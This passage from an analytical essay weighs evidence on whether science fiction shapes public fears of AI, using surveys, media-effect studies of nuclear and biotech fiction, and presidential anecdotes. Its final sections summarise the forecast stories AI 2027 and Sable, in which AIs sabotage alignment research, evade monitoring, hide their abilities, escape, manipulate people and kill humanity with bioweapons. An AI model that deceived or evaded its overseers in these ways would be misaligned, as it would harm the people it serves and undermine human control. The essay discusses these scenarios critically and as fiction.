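The students interviewed after the release of ChatGPT relied less on films for their ideas about AI. In 2021–22, many had used nothing more advanced than Siri, and science fiction was often their main source of ideas about AI's future. By 2024–25, many had used ChatGPT or an image generator, and they talked more about misinformation, lost jobs and unfair decisions. Using AI may not have caused the whole shift, because the two sets of interviews involved different people and news coverage of AI changed a lot between them. Using AI also did not make everyone less worried, and some students thought the films looked more realistic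 now that a program could hold a fluent conversation.

### How many people expect a takeover

The Budapest study included only 60 students, who were young and well educated. *Scary Robots*, by Cave, Coughlan and Dihal, reports a national survey of 1,078 people in Britain, conducted before ChatGPT existed. The survey described eight things AI might do, four hopeful and four worrying. It asked people who had heard of AI whether they had come across each idea, how they felt about it and whether they thought it was likely to come true.

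| What AI might do | Had heard the idea | Concerned | Excited | Thought it likely | Thought it unlikely |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replace people in jobs and relationships | 55% | 51% | 8% | 35% | 12% |
| Make daily life easier | 53% | 13% | 29% | 48% | 5% |
| Let computers become more powerful than us | 44% | 45% | 7% | 30% | 16% |
| Strengthen the military with smarter weapons | 30% | 34% | 17% | 42% | 7% |
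| Please us so well that we prefer it to people | 20% | 51% | 8% | 18% | 25% |
| Let us live forever | 19% | 21% | 25% | 19% | 28% |
| Become the perfect friend | 16% | 30% | 11% | 18% | 26% |
| Make us more machine than human | 13% | 38% | 8% | 12% | 30% |

The researchers called the third idea "Uprising", but respondents never saw that name. They read only that AI "might enable computers to become more powerful than us", a description that fits both the benevolent Minds in Iain M. Banks's novels and Bostrom's paperclip maker. The 30 per cent who thought this likely therefore include an unknown number who expected the computers to be kind or indifferent to us.

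People didn't always think the more familiar ideas were more likely. The idea that computers might become more powerful than us was better known than the idea of smarter weapons, but fewer people thought it likely. Only a fifth had heard that we might come to prefer AI to human company, but half found the idea concerning. If familiar stories were the main source of people's fears about AI, we would expect familiarity and concern to match more closely.

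Differences between men and women also fit poorly with the idea that hearing about a takeover turns people against AI. In Britain, 48 per cent of men and 39 per cent of women had heard that computers might become more powerful than us, but in Brewer and colleagues' American survey, women supported AI less than men did. This comparison is only suggestive, because the countries and questions were different and women may have other reasons to be wary of AI.

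Cave and colleagues also asked people how they would describe AI to a friend. A quarter of the 622 who answered mentioned robots, but only 14 people mentioned fiction. Six of those named the film *A.I. Artificial Intelligence*, possibly just because of its title, and two named *The Terminator*. In Budapest, five students in six mentioned science fiction, probably in large part because they were asked a different question. They had to invent a terrible future, and films like *The Matrix* are an obvious source of ideas for that, whereas people can describe what AI is without drawing on a film.

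### The review that found fiction harmful

*The Influence of Negative Stereotypes in Science Fiction and Fantasy* (Duan, Ma'rof and Zaremohzzabieh, 2024), a systematic review of studies published since 2011, reaches a much more confident conclusion, that negative portrayals significantly increase fear of AI and make people less willing to adopt it. Systematic reviews usually deserve more weight than single studies because the reviewers search by fixed rules and can't simply pick the results they like, but this one deserves less weight than usual.

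The authors started with 1,650 search results and ended with eight studies by one of their counts and nine by another. Several of the nine could not have shown that fiction makes people afraid:

- Gunkel's *The Machine Question* is a book about the moral status of machines, although the review's own rules exclude books.
- Cave and Dihal sorted more than 300 works into hopes and fears, and did not study audiences.
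- Curran and colleagues analysed 292 newspaper articles about AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go.
- Burton and colleagues used science fiction to teach students about the ethics of AI.

The most relevant study in the review is a 2017 survey by Liang and Lee of about 1,500 Americans. People who watched more science fiction were more afraid of robots and AI, but the correlation was only 0.06. Differences in viewing would account for less than 0.5 per cent of the differences in fear, and people who were already afraid may have chosen to watch more of it. The review also attributes a survey of the same fear in the same population to a 2011 article on the ethics of robotics, which looks like a mix-up with Liang and Lee.

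Another survey in the review, by Nader and colleagues, found that people who got information about AI from entertainment were 1.39 times as likely to believe that AI could take their jobs, and also 1.39 times as likely to believe that it could carry out surveillance. Both beliefs are reasonable, and AI could do either without being hostile.

Duan and colleagues' choice of search terms may also have influenced what they found. The terms included "impact of negative stereotypes" and "implications of harmful stereotypes", which would tend to turn up articles by people who already thought the stereotypes did harm. The review leaves out Young and Carpenter's experiment, Brewer and colleagues' survey and the experiment with *Robot and Frank*, none of which found an overall effect on attitudes. Duan and colleagues acknowledge that most of the studies they reviewed were of medium quality and that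 the relationship between fiction and attitudes is not straightforward, but they are much less cautious in their abstract.

### Japan and the West

Writers often cite Japan as a natural experiment, arguing that Americans fear robots because they grew up with *The Terminator*, while the Japanese welcome them because they grew up with stories about friendly robots. This supports premise 3 only if Japanese stories and attitudes are both friendlier to robots than American ones, and the stories caused the difference in attitudes.

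It is plausible that Japanese stories portray AI as friendlier than Western ones do. *Global AI Ethics* (2019) contrasts the *Terminator* films with Mighty Atom, the boy robot known in English as Astro Boy. *How Culture Shapes What People Want From AI* (2024) describes the Japanese film *Sayonara*, in which a faithful android reads poems to a dying woman. According to *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), Japanese pictures often show a robot and a person looking at something together, while Western ones are more confrontational. But these are mostly hand-picked examples, and people disagree about how to classify the same film. *How Culture Shapes What People Want From AI* lists the American film *Her* as dystopian, but it was one of the few films mentioned as a positive example in the Budapest interviews.

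The evidence about attitudes is more mixed. Cave and colleagues cite research in which people in Japan and South Korea were much more positive than Westerners about AI as a friend, while in Britain nearly three times as many people were concerned by the "perfect friend" as were excited by it. Sony's robot dog AIBO and Honda's walking robot ASIMO were popular in Japan. But *Global AI Ethics* also reports that ethnographers have found most Japanese families rather unwilling to use robots to care for elderly relatives. People's feelings about robot pets and carers are weak evidence of what they expect from a superintelligence.

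Flanders and Nungsari (2026), in *Conditional Values*, used recent World Values Survey data from 24 countries on whether people think AI is good or bad for humanity. They grouped the countries by their people's values, without using the answers about AI. Japan's group of ten included the United States, Canada and Sweden, and an average of 61 per cent of people with an opinion thought AI was good. The highest average, almost 66 per cent, came from a group made up of Bangladesh, Egypt, Indonesia and Morocco, where attitudes to AI aren't usually attributed to friendly robot cartoons. This suggests that a country can be optimistic about AI without a character like Doraemon. The results don't refute the claim about Japan, because a group average can hide a large difference between Japan and the United States.

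The best predictor of a favourable view was the belief that science and technology make the world better, which was among the leading predictors in all 24 countries. Friendly stories might have helped to create that belief in Japan, but the researchers' other themes, such as religion, trust in institutions and news use, don't include fiction, so the results can't show whether stories had this effect.

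Even if Japanese people are friendlier to AI, something else could have caused both the attitude and the stories. Some scholars point to Shinto, in which objects can have spirits. *How Culture Shapes What People Want From AI* proposes that cultures differ in how they think about the self and its relation to other things. Compared with Chinese respondents, European Americans in its surveys wanted more control over AI and wanted it to have less autonomy and no emotions. The surveys didn't include Japanese people, and they asked what people wanted from an ideal AI rather than what they expected. But if Japanese people differ from European Americans in a similar way, that could have led artists to draw friendly robots and audiences to like them, even if the cartoons never changed anyone's mind about AI.

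A comparison within Japan would be more informative, for example between people who grew up with a lot of robot manga and people who preferred baseball stories. This wouldn't be an experiment either, because fans choose their own comics, but both groups would at least share a religion, a language and a government.

### The reasons people give for fearing AI

Americans are worried about AI. The Star's *More than half of US says AI likely to harm them* (2026) reports that the results of a Quinnipiac University poll fit with other surveys showing growing concern about lost jobs and misinformation. In the same poll, 65 per cent opposed building an AI data centre in their community, mainly because of electricity costs, water use and noise. Quinnipiac University (2026) also found that 76 per cent thought they could trust information from AI only some of the time or hardly ever. They are probably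 thinking of mistakes and made-up facts, and can distrust AI's information without believing that AI is hostile.

Other pollsters let people answer in their own words, which makes it easier for them to mention a robot uprising. Civiqs' *Public Perceptions of AI* (2025) draws on polling of more than 10,000 Americans, two-thirds of whom did not trust AI to be safe. Their main reasons were inaccurate information, misuse by malicious people, and insufficient control and regulation. In Change Research's *Americans Feel AI’s Impact and Worry About the Future*, job loss was by far the most common answer. However, respondents were asked about the next five years, so anyone who expects a machine takeover later than that would have had no reason to mention it.

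Recent accidents don't seem to have changed what people worry about most. TechRadar's *Over half of Americans are concerned about AI in daily life* mentions AI escaping from tests and causing havoc, but reports that the main fear in a new Pew Research poll was still that AI would replace people at work.

A question from the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Public Attitudes on AI* (2026) comes closer to distinguishing hostile from indifferent AI. About 70 per cent of Americans agreed that using AI in science and technology will have harmful outcomes that nobody intended, compared with 52 per cent who expected valuable unintended ones. An indifferent AI would cause unintended harm, but so would a faulty drug trial or a badly designed bridge, and most respondents were probably thinking of harms like those.

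These polls suggest that hostile AI isn't most Americans' main fear. They don't show how many people expect it, because someone can worry most about unemployment and still think there is a fair chance that machines will turn on us. Some people may also be too embarrassed to mention killer robots to a pollster. A better question would describe an AI much more capable than people and ask how likely it is to want to harm them, to harm them while pursuing something else, or to reliably act for their good.

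American opinion of AI has also changed faster than fiction has. Gallup (2026) found that attitudes improved for two years and then cooled in 2026, especially among young adults, who became more sceptical about AI's effect on jobs, among other things. The share of AI films with a villainous AI has hardly changed in seventy years, so it can't easily explain why opinion rose and fell within three years. It could still help explain why so many people were uneasy about AI to begin with.

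## What nuclear and biotechnology fiction did to opinion and policy

Nuclear weapons and genetic engineering have existed long enough for us to partly compare what audiences expected of them with what they did, which nobody can yet do for superintelligence. Both inspired decades of frightening fiction, and pollsters asked the public about both. There is also some record of what presidents watched and read while making policy on them. On the whole, the stories drew attention to a danger more than they changed opinions about it, and their effects on policy were smaller than popular accounts suggest.

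### *The Day After* and its audience

On 20 November 1983, the American network ABC broadcast *The Day After*, a film about a nuclear attack on Kansas and Missouri. *Remember! it's Only a Movie!* (Overpeck, 2012) reports that about 100 million people watched, more than had watched any earlier television film. The main characters, who include a surgeon, a farming family, a medical student and an airman, follow a crisis in Germany on the news while they work or plan a wedding. By the end most of them are dead or dying, and viewers never learn which side fired first.

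ABC tried not to look partisan, partly because it feared losing advertisers. It dropped a reference to the Pershing missiles that the United States was about to deploy in Western Europe. But the film-makers turned down help from the Department of Defense, which had insisted that the script blame the Soviet Union.

People on both sides of the nuclear debate expected the film to change minds. Activists in the freeze movement, which wanted the two superpowers to stop adding to their arsenals, got hold of advance copies and organised viewing parties across the country. Conservatives predicted hysteria, and some psychiatrists advised people not to watch alone. Doctors in one anti-nuclear group cleared their schedules for the next day to help distraught viewers.

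Few viewers needed the help, though some were badly shaken. Overpeck reports that the telephone hotlines stayed mostly quiet and that one child asked, "When is it supposed to be scary?" A telephone survey of parents the following night also found that the film had not upset children much, though it had upset older children more than younger ones.

### What the before-and-after studies found

Crossen, Smith and colleagues (1986), in *Before and after the day after*, surveyed random national samples by telephone before and after *The Day After* on the evening it aired. They found that the film did not transform people's views of nuclear war or of American weapons. They also found no sign of a new movement against the weapons in messages to the White House, Congress, ABC and anti-nuclear groups. Support for President Reagan rose, although many people had expected the film to damage his policies.

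Because all the interviews took place in one evening, some other event is unlikely to have caused the change. But the interviews measured only people's first reactions, and a viewer might need a few days to reconsider a policy.

Overpeck cites a George Washington University poll in which support for a freeze also stayed the same. William Adams, one of Crossen's co-authors, taught at that university, so this may be the same research and not a second confirmation. Support had little room to grow, since some polls had already put it at eight in ten in 1982.

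Schofield and Pavelchak (1989), in *Fallout From The Day After*, came to a different conclusion. They surveyed households two weeks before the broadcast and questioned the same people again afterwards. Nuclear war had become more prominent in respondents' minds, and their estimates of its probability had changed. They thought they were less likely to survive such a war and were less keen to survive it. They also felt less able to prevent it, but were more likely to say they intended to take part in anti-nuclear activities.

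These results are compatible with those of Crossen and colleagues. Schofield and Pavelchak point out that most published polls had asked about government policy, while many of the changes they found were in people's feelings and in what people expected to happen to them. Someone can become much more frightened of nuclear war and still think that a large arsenal is the best way to prevent it.

Many of the changes also appeared in people who had not watched the film. Schofield and Pavelchak attribute this to the controversy around it, which non-viewers could hardly avoid. That is plausible, but Soviet negotiators also walked out of the Geneva missile talks three days after the broadcast, and that could have frightened both groups.

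In *The Political Impact of Prime-Time Television* (1985), the political scientists Stanley Feldman and Lee Sigelman also compared answers from before and after the broadcast. They found that much of the film's effect came indirectly, through the surrounding news coverage and discussion, and that the film increased attention and knowledge more than it changed attitudes. Similarly, the Budapest student felt influenced by *The Terminator* without having seen it.

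Oddly, a film about the horrors of nuclear war helped a president who was building more nuclear weapons. One reason may be that Reagan's Secretary of State, George Shultz, appeared on ABC straight after the film and said it vividly showed why nuclear war was unacceptable, a position he said had always been American policy. Another may be that viewers interpreted the film to fit what they already believed. Overpeck describes two families whom a news programme interviewed after the broadcast, who agreed on the film's message but did not change their minds. The family that favoured a nuclear freeze called the film a slap in the face for complacent people, and the family that favoured deterrence called it propaganda.

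*Time* magazine reported a poll in which viewers thought nuclear war was less likely after watching the film. Perhaps they reasoned that no leader who had seen such a thing would start a war, or perhaps Shultz reassured them. Either way, a vivid, frightening film doesn't reliably make people think the danger is more probable.

### Whether the film came too late to frighten people

Americans were already very worried about nuclear war before *The Day After*. Powell (2023), in *Nuclear Autumn, Nuclear Winter*, averaged poll results from the period and found that the share of people who thought nuclear war likely or inevitable was highest in 1982, at about 40 per cent, compared with about 39 per cent in 1983. The difference is too small to establish a peak, especially because each average combines a few questions with different wordings and time limits.

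Polls that repeated a question in the same words are more informative. In June 1983, 51 per cent of people said they worried "a lot" about the possibility of nuclear war. The figure rose to 59 per cent by late September and was 60 per cent in December, after the film. Almost all of the rise came before the broadcast, between June and late September. During those months, the Soviet Union shot down a Korean airliner, killing all 269 people aboard.

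More people did name nuclear war as the country's main concern after the film. The figure was 18 per cent in an early December survey, compared with an average of 9 per cent for the year. But even after so much publicity, 52 per cent of respondents in that survey named the economy.

Much of the earlier fear came from the government's own statements. In *Reagan and Nuclear Disarmament*, Wittner blames the weapons build-up and the administration's "loose talk of nuclear war" for the public's anxiety and the mass protests that followed. One official said most people could survive an attack by digging a hole and covering it with a door and some earth, provided there were enough shovels.

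Fear also fell when international relations improved. *Diminished Expectations of Nuclear War and Increased Personal Savings* reports that at the end of 1983, 52 per cent of Americans thought a world war within ten years was at least as likely as not. By 1989, the figure was 29 per cent. Americans still remembered *The Day After*, but by then they had also seen Reagan and the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev sign a treaty to destroy a whole class of nuclear missiles.

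### What *Oppenheimer* changed

Christopher Nolan's *Oppenheimer* (2023), about the physicist who led the development of the atomic bomb, raised similar hopes among campaigners. To find out whether the film met those hopes, researchers surveyed 1,003 Italians a few months before its release and another 1,095 afterwards. Italy was a good place to ask because it hosts American nuclear weapons.

By the second survey, 214 people had seen the film. They were younger, more educated and more often male than those who had not, so a simple comparison would have mixed the film's effects with those of age, education and sex. The researchers used statistical weighting and matching to compare viewers with similar people who had not seen it. The strictest comparison was with people who planned to see the film but had not yet done so.

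Viewers were more supportive of arms-control negotiations, by 4 to 8 per cent on a seven-point scale. The film had no reliable effect on support for removing the American weapons from Italy, having more nuclear weapons, or using them.

Even the effect on arms control is uncertain. The researchers estimated it another way, by predicting who in the first survey would go on to see the film, and only 51 of 90 versions of that calculation gave a significant result. Among people who had not seen the film, they also compared those who planned to see it with those who didn't. About 35 per cent of these comparisons on arms control found a difference, which the film itself can't explain. Publicity may have influenced people who were interested in the film, or the statistical adjustments may have failed to remove a difference that already existed.

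*Oppenheimer* is also three hours long and dwells on both the excitement of building the bomb and its maker's guilt. A viewer could leave thinking that nuclear weapons are dangerous and that they won a war, which roughly matches the survey answers. A film with a plainer message might have had a larger effect.

### Reagan and *The Day After*

A film that hardly changes public opinion could still matter a great deal if it changes the mind of one powerful person. The usual example is *The Day After*, which Reagan watched on tape at Camp David about six weeks before the broadcast. In his *Diary Entry* for 10 October, Reagan (1983) called it powerfully done and wrote that it "left me greatly depressed". He then wrote that the country must do all it can "to have a deterrent" and to see that nuclear war never happens. Deterrence was already his policy, so the entry does not clearly show a change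 of mind, although people often quote his words about being depressed as if they did.

Two days before the broadcast, Reagan wrote in his diary that the film was "anti-nuke" propaganda and that "we're going to take it over" (*Diary Entry*, 18 November 1983). Shultz was to say on ABC that the film showed why the government should keep doing what it was doing. Hänni (2016), in *A chance for a propaganda coup?*, found that officials and conservative groups worked together and succeeded in turning the debate from the horrors of nuclear war to the best way of preventing one. Reagan also went ahead with deploying the Pershing missiles.

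Some of the evidence that *The Day After* changed Reagan's views is false. According to a popular story, which Powell repeats, Reagan sent the director, Nicholas Meyer, a telegram crediting the film with a part in the 1987 missile treaty. Meyer said in 2010 that the telegram was a myth and that the sentiment came from a friend's letter. *Apocalypse Television*, the Arms Control Association's review of a book about the film, also misquotes Reagan's diary as "deeply affected", a phrase that is not in the entry for 10 October.

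The political scientist Beth Fischer makes a more serious case for the film's influence. According to American Foreign Relations' *Cold War Termination*, she argues that Reagan changed course on the Soviet Union before Gorbachev came to power. She lists the film among several causes, including Able Archer, a NATO exercise in early November 1983 that rehearsed the steps towards a nuclear war. The article objects that Reagan had been showing some flexibility towards Moscow since the spring, well before any of these events.

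Bangor Daily News' *Lessons from Reagan 1983 war scare* (2013) makes a good case that the Able Archer exercise mattered more. A British spy in the KGB had reported that Soviet leaders feared an attack, and they may have thought the exercise was preparation for one. Reagan concluded that they might be more afraid of the West than he had realised. In his diary for 18 November, the day he dismissed the film as propaganda, he wrote that the Soviets were "so paranoid about being attacked" that someone ought to tell them nobody intended to attack them. He also had a "most sobering" briefing that day on the American plan for nuclear war.

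Reagan also disliked nuclear weapons before the film came out. According to History News Network, he intended to share with the Soviet Union the missile-defence system he had announced in March 1983, so that both sides could disarm. Military History Now's *The Day After* (2023) credits the film with helping to bring about a "stark reversal" in policy, but also says Reagan already secretly wanted to abolish nuclear weapons.

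That article also describes the Soviet leader Yuri Andropov lying in hospital during Able Archer with a trembling finger on his nuclear suitcase. The suitcase apparently didn't enter service until 1985, after Andropov's death. The real events of 1983 were frightening, but a finger on a button is easier to picture than worrying intelligence reports.

The film clearly upset Reagan, and it may have strengthened an aversion to nuclear war that he already felt. It is impossible to say how much it contributed beyond that, because the airliner, the war plan and the intelligence about Soviet fears all came within the same few months.

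### *WarGames* and computer security

*WarGames* (1983) has a better claim to have changed policy. In the film, a teenager looking for new video games accidentally dials into a military computer and starts a simulation of nuclear war, which the computer then tries to carry out for real. The computer is an indifferent AI, since it is only trying to win the game and has nothing against people.

The journalist Fred Kaplan describes the film's influence in *Dark Territory* (2016). Reagan watched it at Camp David on 4 June 1983. At a White House meeting a few days later, he described the plot and asked General John Vessey, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, whether something like it could really happen. Vessey looked into it and reported that the problem was much worse than the president thought. In September 1984, Reagan signed NSDD-145, a directive on the security of government computers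 and communications, which gave the National Security Agency a leading role in protecting them.

The screening and the directive are documented, but the exchange with Vessey comes from later accounts. If those accounts are accurate, Reagan's question started an inquiry that might otherwise have come later or not at all. The concern predated the film, though. The computer scientist Willis Ware had warned about the weaknesses of networked computers in 1967, and the National Security Agency had its own reasons for wanting more authority. Congress thought the directive gave the agency too much power, and in 1987 it moved responsibility for most civilian systems to another agency.

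*WarGames* was also unusually well researched. Its writers consulted Ware, who told them their plot was plausible. They visited NORAD, the command that watches for missile attacks on North America, and met its commander, General James Hartinger. One of the writers recalls in an interview with MEL Magazine that Hartinger loved the film's message, "don't get humans out of the loop". Reagan treated the film as a reason to ask about a danger, not as evidence that the danger existed. His question had an effect because the experts who looked into it found a real problem.

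The film had shown both the danger of people breaking into computers and the danger of what a computer might do when left in charge of missiles. The directive addressed only the first, which officials already knew how to investigate.

### Clinton and *The Cobra Event*

Richard Preston's novel *The Cobra Event* (1997) is about a scientist who releases a genetically engineered virus in New York. Victims attack their own bodies before they die. Bill Clinton read the book soon after it came out, and *The New York Times* reported in 1998 that it had alarmed him enough that he asked officials how credible it was. That April he met a group of scientists to discuss biological weapons, and in May he announced new measures against such weapons, including a stockpile of medicines and vaccines.

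The novel probably increased Clinton's interest in biodefence, which the government was already working on. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, which had also tried to make biological weapons, released nerve gas on the Tokyo subway in 1995. Clinton signed a directive on terrorism that June, and in 1996 Congress paid for cities to train for chemical and biological attacks. Iraq had also admitted to making biological weapons.

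These anecdotes are also subject to a selection effect. Reagan watched hundreds of films as president, and historians write about the two that seem to have mattered. Nobody keeps a list of the alarming films and novels that didn't lead a president to act. A film that changed the world also makes a good story, so people are likely to retell it and leave out the directive from three years earlier.

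### Cloning, modified food and gene editing

People who argue about biotechnology have famous fiction to draw on. Frankenstein's creature is the standard example of a scientist's work going out of control. Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World* (1932), which critics of cloning and embryo selection often cite, describes a state that grows people in bottles and fits each class for its work. In Michael Crichton's *Jurassic Park* (1990) and Steven Spielberg's film of it, a company clones dinosaurs for a theme park and can't keep them contained.

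These works have influenced the language. In 1992 Paul Lewis, an English professor in Boston, called genetically modified crops "Frankenfood" in a letter to *The New York Times*, and opponents of the crops soon adopted the word. The works have reached leaders too. Jay Lefkowitz, an adviser to George W. Bush, recalled in *Commentary* in 2008 that he had read passages from *Brave New World* aloud in the Oval Office while Bush was deciding whether to fund research on embryonic stem cells. Bush restricted the funding, but he had already opposed research that destroyed embryos when he ran for president.

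In *Understanding Citizen Perceptions of Science Controversy* (2007), Matthew Nisbet and Robert Goidel analysed a national American survey from 2003. They found that people who watched more science fiction on television were more likely to support therapeutic cloning, in which scientists clone an embryo to obtain cells for medical treatment. This result doesn't fit the idea that alarming fiction turns people against biotechnology. Religious and political values influenced opinion much more than viewing habits did.

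People who already find technology exciting may watch more science fiction, but the survey shows that a genre's effect is hard to guess from its most famous cautionary stories. Frequent viewers see plenty of doctors curing people with advanced medicine as well as the occasional mad scientist.

Surveys about gene editing suggest that people judge its purpose more than the technology itself. In a 2018 Pew Research Center survey, 72 per cent of Americans thought it appropriate to change a baby's genes to treat a serious disease the baby would have at birth, but only 19 per cent thought it appropriate to do so to make a baby more intelligent. *Brave New World* could have influenced this difference, but people who have never read it can also distinguish between curing a sick child and improving a healthy one. The survey had no questions about fiction, so it can't distinguish these explanations.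 Even after decades of stories about designer babies, though, most respondents accepted the medical use.

Genetically modified food allows a rough comparison between Europe and the United States. *Jurassic Park* was a huge success in both, but in the late 1990s Europeans were much more hostile to modified food than Americans were. George Gaskell and colleagues (1999), in *Worlds Apart?*, found that Americans trusted their regulators more, while Europeans were more likely to hold menacing beliefs about the food, such as that eating a modified fruit could alter a person's own genes. Although those beliefs resemble something from a film, Americans had seen the same film, so other differences must explain most of the gap. European governments had also just mishandled an outbreak of mad cow disease, after years of telling people that beef was safe.

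*Frankenstein* was first published in Britain, yet Britain allowed research on human embryos in 1990 and the cloning of embryos for research in 2001. The media scholar Jenny Kitzinger argues that when scientists meet public resistance, they sometimes blame fiction to avoid answering reasonable worries ("Why resemblance to fiction does not refute a danger").

### The dangers that fiction stressed and the ones that came

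The usual complaint about dramatic fiction is that it makes people fear the wrong things. For these two technologies, we can partly check.

| Story | Danger it stressed | What has happened |
|---|---|---|
| *The Day After* | Nuclear war between the superpowers | No such war, but several false alarms, and cancers from weapons tests |
| *WarGames* | A teenager and a computer nearly start a nuclear war | No such case, but constant theft and sabotage by spies and criminals |
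| *The Cobra Event* | A lone scientist spreads an engineered virus | Letters containing ordinary anthrax killed five Americans in 2001 |
| *Brave New World* | A state breeds its citizens in classes | No such state, but private companies sell parents genetic scores for their embryos |
| *Jurassic Park* | Cloned animals escape and kill people | No such escape, but weeds have evolved resistance to the weedkiller used on modified crops |

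The stories were often right about the general area of a danger but wrong about how it would arrive. In the anthrax case, Preston was wrong about the germ, but his villain was close to the culprit the FBI identified, a scientist at an army laboratory. Some critics dispute the FBI's conclusion.

Many of the real harms would have made poor films because nobody involved was trying to create a monster or rule the world. American nuclear tests in Nevada spread radioactive iodine over pastures, cows ate the grass, and children drank the milk. The National Cancer Institute estimated in the 1990s that this would cause between 11,000 and 212,000 extra cases of thyroid cancer. Hollywood did make films about radiation from weapons tests, but in *Them!* (1954) the radiation produces giant ants. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a Soviet military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, apparently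 because someone had failed to replace a filter. Jesse Gelsinger, an 18-year-old volunteer in an American gene-therapy trial, died in 1999 when his immune system reacted to the virus that carried the treatment.

This record supports Bostrom's point about good-story bias, since the harms people overlooked were mostly undramatic. The dramatic dangers may still have been real. If the chance of a nuclear war had been 1 per cent every year since 1945, the world would still have had about a 44 per cent chance of reaching 2026 without one. The false alarms also suggest that luck played some part. In September 1983 a Soviet warning system reported incoming American missiles, and the duty officer correctly decided that the report was a mistake.

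A frightening story can also help prevent what it describes, in which case its failure to come true is no evidence against it. The histories of *The Day After* and *WarGames* suggest that this effect is usually modest, but it is large enough to make it unfair to judge storytellers only by whether their stories came true.

Fiction sometimes gets the details right as well. *The China Syndrome*, a thriller about a nuclear power station, opened in March 1979, about two weeks before the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. In the film, operators reduce the reactor's cooling water because a faulty gauge shows too much. The operators at Three Mile Island made much the same mistake because of misleading instrument readings. This was partly coincidence, but the film-makers had consulted engineers and borrowed from real incidents. Overpeck recounts that *The China Syndrome* also gave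 an ABC executive the idea for *The Day After*, a film about nuclear war.

### Bombs and genes have no motives

AI differs from nuclear weapons and DNA in that it may have motives of its own. Viewers of *The Day After* had to judge what a nuclear bomb would do to Kansas City and whether anyone would ever fire one. The first is a question of physics, which the bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki had already largely answered. With a superintelligence, the main uncertainty is what it would aim to do, and there is no comparable event to learn from, so fiction has more room to influence beliefs.

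In the nuclear debate, Americans disagreed about whether Soviet leaders wanted to conquer the West or feared it. This was the debate's closest parallel to today's disagreement about what an advanced AI would want. The film *The Day After* didn't address Soviet intentions, because it left open who had started the war. Reagan changed his view of those intentions after intelligence reports and a war scare, and he could later test his new view by meeting Gorbachev.

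ABC also made *Amerika* (1987), a series set in a United States under Soviet control, which did portray Soviet intentions. Silvo Lenart and Kathleen McGraw (1989) found that watching it made several of people's attitudes more conservative, whatever their politics had been. Most researchers found that *The Day After* had less effect on views about policy. The studies used different methods, and two programmes are far too few to establish a rule, but we would expect this contrast if fiction influences beliefs about an enemy's character more easily than beliefs about a weapon.

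*Jurassic Park* may be a better model for AI than *The Day After*, despite its record on biotechnology. The dinosaurs have their own aims, and they kill people because they are hungry or defending their territory. Their makers wrongly believed they had stopped the animals from breeding. This is close to the argument about indifferent AI, and audiences followed it easily, though it helped that they already knew how hungry animals behave.

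## Forecasts of AI written as stories

Some of the most widely read stories about AI are forecasts. Like novelists, forecasters want people to keep reading, but they also want to be right, and some publish their reasoning and check their predictions later. So they are a harder test of premise 4 than screenwriters, who have no particular reason to care what is likely.

### *AI 2027*

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a small non-profit, published *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025), which describes, date by date, how AI might overtake people within a few years. Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author, used to work at OpenAI. The authors drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people, and said their goal was "predictive accuracy".

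In the story, a fictional American company called OpenBrain builds AIs that do the coding for its AI research. China steals one, which tightens the race between the two countries. During 2027 the AIs improve themselves until they far surpass people at every mental task. OpenBrain's staff find signs that a model called Agent-4 is sabotaging research on alignment, the effort to make AI pursue the goals people intend. Someone leaks the evidence, and a committee of officials and executives votes on whether to slow down.

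The story has two endings. If the committee keeps racing, Agent-4 builds a successor to serve its own goals, AIs come to run almost everything, and in 2030 they kill nearly everyone with a bioweapon. If the committee slows down, a few months of extra work are enough to make an AI that does what people want.

Eli Lifland, another of the authors, explained the AIs' motives in *50* (2026), an episode of the AI safety podcast AXRP. The AIs in the story come to want power, resources and other things that are useful for almost any purpose, and they want them for their own sake. They hold no grudge against anyone, so they are indifferent AIs, though a machine that wants power for its own sake is close to one that wants to dominate. The authors didn't know what goals such an AI would have, so they listed several possibilities and used the most likely one, to which Lifland gives a chance of perhaps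 10 or 20 per cent.

Extinction is also less certain than it appears in the story. Lifland puts the chance that a misaligned AI would kill everyone below 50 per cent, and says many of the authors put it close to 50 when they wrote the story. Keeping people alive would take few of the AI's resources, and it might care about them very slightly. Extinction is a clearer ending than one in which the AI moves everyone to Antarctica, but Lifland doesn't say that the authors chose it for that reason.

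Lifland says they wrote a story because readers find a scenario more pressing than an abstract argument and are more likely to finish it. The blogger Scott Alexander rewrote the drafts to make them more engaging, which Lifland thinks was probably a very large part of their success. This fits the media experiments, which suggest that stories influence beliefs mainly by attracting a bigger audience. Inference Magazine's article *AI 2027* recommends reading the scenario both as a forecast and as speculative fiction meant to convert people to the authors' "millenarian thought".

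Many readers fixed on the date in the title. The authors had thought 2027 the single most likely year for advanced AI to arrive, but their medians, the dates by which they thought it was as likely as not to have arrived, were somewhat later. They added a note to the website in November 2025 to explain this. People who summarise the story also tend to leave out the hopeful ending. Axios' *First look* (2026) describes it as a report "predicting dire outcomes", which is fair in that the authors thought the race ending was more likely.

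### The story of Sable

The first part of Yudkowsky and Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (September 2025) argues that companies can't reliably give an AI the goals they want, and that a superintelligence with other goals would kill everyone. Alexander's *Book Review* (2025) describes one of their examples, a chatbot called Mink trained to keep users talking. Without hating anyone, a superintelligent Mink might cage people and force them to chat, prefer artificial partners and kill the real ones, or end up wanting strings of nonsense text that excite it more than any conversation.

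The second part of the book is a story in which a company named Galvanic runs an AI called Sable on 200,000 chips for sixteen hours to solve mathematics problems. Sable starts to think in ways that the company's alarms can't detect. It could prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous claim about prime numbers, but holds back to avoid attention. Copies of it escape, steal cryptocurrency and recruit people, including some who think Sable is their boyfriend. Sable then releases a virus that causes what seems like a mild cold and, a month later, an average of twelve kinds of cancer per victim. People give Sable enormous computing power to look for cures, until it no longer needs their help. It may then kill them directly, or its factories may give off enough heat to boil the oceans.

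Alexander, who had a rival story to defend in *AI 2027*, calls the Sable story "unnecessarily dramatic sci-fi". He objects most to Sable's ability to become much cleverer by running on more chips at once, which he sees as an invention that conveniently justifies the authors' belief that an AI could become dangerous almost overnight. He also suspects that they included the hacking and the plague so that Sable would earn its power, as a character in a novel has to. He thinks people would simply hand over the economy, and he praises *AI 2027* for being boring by comparison.

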